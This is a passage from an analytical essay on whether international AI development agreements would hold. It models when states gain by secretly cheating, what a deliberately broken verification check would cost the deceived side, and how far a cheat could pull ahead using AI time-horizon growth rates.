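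So for about 15 years the United States had no check to lull it and still did not find out what was happening. The absence of a check did not produce the extra effort that would have made up for it. (It had staked little, however. Nixon thought that biological weapons had little military value to a country with nuclear ones.)

The lack of a check did not reassure the Soviet side either. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own until he visited their former facilities in December 1991. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat's laboratories earlier that year, their hosts cleaned up beforehand and lied to them, but the visitors still left convinced that the programme was offensive. That check was better than none, even though the Soviets had tried to corrupt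 it, because trained people were there and could notice inconsistencies.

### When cheating on an AI agreement would pay

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of whether an agreement on AI would hold. Two major powers or blocs each choose between keeping the agreement and secretly breaking it. Once one side detects a violation, it also abandons the agreement, and an unrestricted race follows. The payoffs use four quantities:

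- U(C), the value of an agreement that both sides keep, set at 1.
- U(W), the value of winning the race with a decisive technological lead.
- P(doom), the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, which is worth 0. Losing the race is also worth 0.
- P(W | D), the chance that the side that defects first goes on to win.

A state does better by keeping the agreement when

$$U(W)\,\bigl(1-P(\text{doom})\bigr)\,P(W\mid D) < 1$$

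In their example, Aarne and Petrie take a victory to be worth at most 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe to be at least 10%. They base the second figure on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. They use a higher figure because the researchers were allowing for the possibility that states would cooperate. With these values, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%.

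If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, a state never gains by cheating. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U(W), but their inequality makes it 1 − 1/U(W), which is one-third in the example, not two-thirds. They acknowledge that the result is unrealistic, since a state sure of winning could use some of its lead to make its AI safer.

The model has no separate probability of detection. How quickly the other side notices affects only P(W | D), the defector's chance of winning. That chance is close to 50% if the other side notices at once, because both then start the race together, and much higher if it notices late.

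The same inequality applies to a state's decision to join. Under the example's values, a leader that expects to win an open race with 80% probability would stay out, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, more than 1. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the weaker side offered concessions that made the agreement worth more. Daley similarly argues that strategic arms agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity, and that a country expecting a lasting monopoly from being first in AI has little reason to accept monitoring.

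### When the real chance of detection is lower than the believed one

The model becomes more useful here with a detection probability added. Suppose, for illustration, that a violation detected early leaves the cheat with a 50% chance of winning, and one that escapes early detection gives it 95%. If the chance of early detection is *d*, then

$$P(W\mid D) = 0.95 - 0.45\,d$$

and the agreement in the example is stable when *d* is above about 47%.

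Suppose both governments believe that the checks would catch a violation early 80% of the time. Cheating then looks worth 0.80 to either of them, less than the 1 they get from cooperating, so both comply. Now one side secretly breaks enough of the system that the real chance of early detection is 20%. Its chance of winning by defecting rises to 86% and the value of cheating rises to 1.16, so it defects. The other side, still using the 80% figure, concludes that the agreement is stable and stays in it.

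On these numbers the deceived state ends up with 0.19, compared with 0.68 in an open race with even odds. A secretly broken check therefore leaves it about half a point worse off than having no agreement, while an agreement that both sides keep would leave it about a third of a point better off. The state does better on average by entering the agreement if the chance that its rival is secretly cheating is below 40%.

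| Assumptions | Value of an open race | Value of being deceived | Break-even chance that the rival is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie's example | 0.68 | 0.19 | 40% |
| Catastrophe 30% likely, not 10% | 0.53 | 0.15 | 56% |
| Winning worth 2, not 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 13% |
| Losing worth 0.3, not 0 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 33% |

Whether a government would pause or disarm depends on how it ranks losing the race against a catastrophe. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, an open race is nearly as good as cooperation, so the government gains little by risking an agreement. If catastrophe is likely, the open race is so bad that even a doubtful agreement is better. The last row addresses a weakness that Aarne and Petrie admit, which is that states would surely rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by machines.

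In the 30% row, a rival that shared the government's estimate of the danger would not cheat, because defecting would be worth only 0.90 to it. The government can judge how much an agreement is worth to it from its own fear of AI, but whether the agreement holds depends on the rival's fear, which a check on chips cannot measure.

A ruleset-based agreement would make the deceived state's position worse, since its own chips would still be bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think most attacks would be slow if someone had to tamper with chips by hand, but they can't rule out a software flaw that would free many chips at once. Under a verification-based agreement, each side keeps its chips working and unlocked, so if the agreement collapses, both can restart immediately, and the race may be faster and more dangerous than the one they had stopped.

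Discovering a violation need not end the agreement, although the model assumes it does. Aarne and Petrie expect trust to be hard to rebuild, because a rival that finds one secret data centre will wonder how many others there are. A state that wanted to rebuild trust could accept more intrusive inspections for a while.

### How large a lead a cheat could gain

P(W | D) depends on how far ahead the cheat gets before anyone notices. One rough measure uses *time horizons*, a statistic from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, estimates that time horizons double every 4.2 months, using a stricter version that requires 80% success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*,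 from the same year, puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

If a cheating state continues at full pace while its rival pauses, and its AI time horizon doubles every four months, that horizon grows by a factor of $2^{6/4}$, or about 2.8, in six months and by a factor of 8 in a year. If secrecy halves its pace, growing by a factor of 2.8 takes a full year. These results depend very much on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

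| Doubling time | Six months at full pace | Twelve months at full pace | Twelve months at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 17 times | 4.1 times |
| Four months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Seven months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 1.8 times |

The effect of cheating also depends on who starts ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate and a four-month doubling time, if China cheated at full pace, it would catch up after six months and be 2.8 times ahead after a year. At half pace, it would take the full year to catch up. If the United States cheated instead, it would start 2.8 times ahead, and a year at full pace would extend its lead to about 23 times.

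These figures are crude and could be wrong in either direction. Covert work is normally slower, because a cheat that must hide its chips will have fewer of them than the leading developers, and a small vetted team will have fewer ideas than an open industry. But a state that has defeated the checks on its declared chips can use its ordinary data centres and power supplies and disguise only the work, so its pace could be closer to full speed than to half.

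The honest side would still make some progress. Daley points out that better algorithms let a permitted training run produce a stronger model, and that giving a model more computing time during use can add abilities without a new training run. The research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft are meant to prevent the first kind of progress. Any progress that remained legal would reduce the cheat's relative gain.

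Task length is also a poor measure of power. An AI system that can manage a 16-day job is more useful than a rival that can manage a two-day job, but the statistic doesn't measure how much better it would be at breaking into a network or designing a weapon, or whether the other side could defend itself. METR says its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, a length the strongest models reached in 2026. The trend could also speed up. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI systems came to do most AI research, they might produce far more capable successors within months or a couple of years. A six-month lead at that point could matter more than a two-year lead would now.

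A year without detection is a cautious assumption, because detection in the inspection example took 1.7 years even without a check, and 3.1 years with a broken check and half as many inspections. Extending the four-month trend over those longer periods gives factors in the tens and hundreds, which are too speculative to be of much use.

### The alternative is a race

A lead of 2.8 or 8 times is the honest state's loss compared with a pause that both sides keep. For a government deciding whether to trust a check, the relevant comparison is with no agreement, in which case the rival would be developing AI openly. After a year of horizons doubling every four months, both sides would have AI systems with horizons eight times longer. The honest state would have kept its relative position, but any danger from the systems themselves would have arrived without delay.

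If the rival cheats at half pace, the world's most advanced AI after that year has reached only 2.8 times its starting level. Someone who mainly fears the technology, as Scher and colleagues do, could call even this broken pause an improvement, because the frontier has moved half as far. Someone who mainly fears the rival would call it the worst outcome, because only the country that lied kept advancing. Secrecy also makes the rival's work less safe, which counts against the benefit of the delay, because a secret programme can't ask outside researchers to test its models and nobody outside it would learn of an accident.

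How much of the loss is permanent depends on what the honest state kept. Bunn's point that reversing course is far harder once a country has destroyed its weapons applies less to AI, because a state that pauses still has its chips. If the chips aren't locked and the state has kept its researchers and data centres ready, it can resume training within days of discovering the deception. It would then be behind by the cheat's lead, perhaps six months of progress. Scher and colleagues estimated a similar gap between the United States and China in 2025, when China was still a serious competitor.
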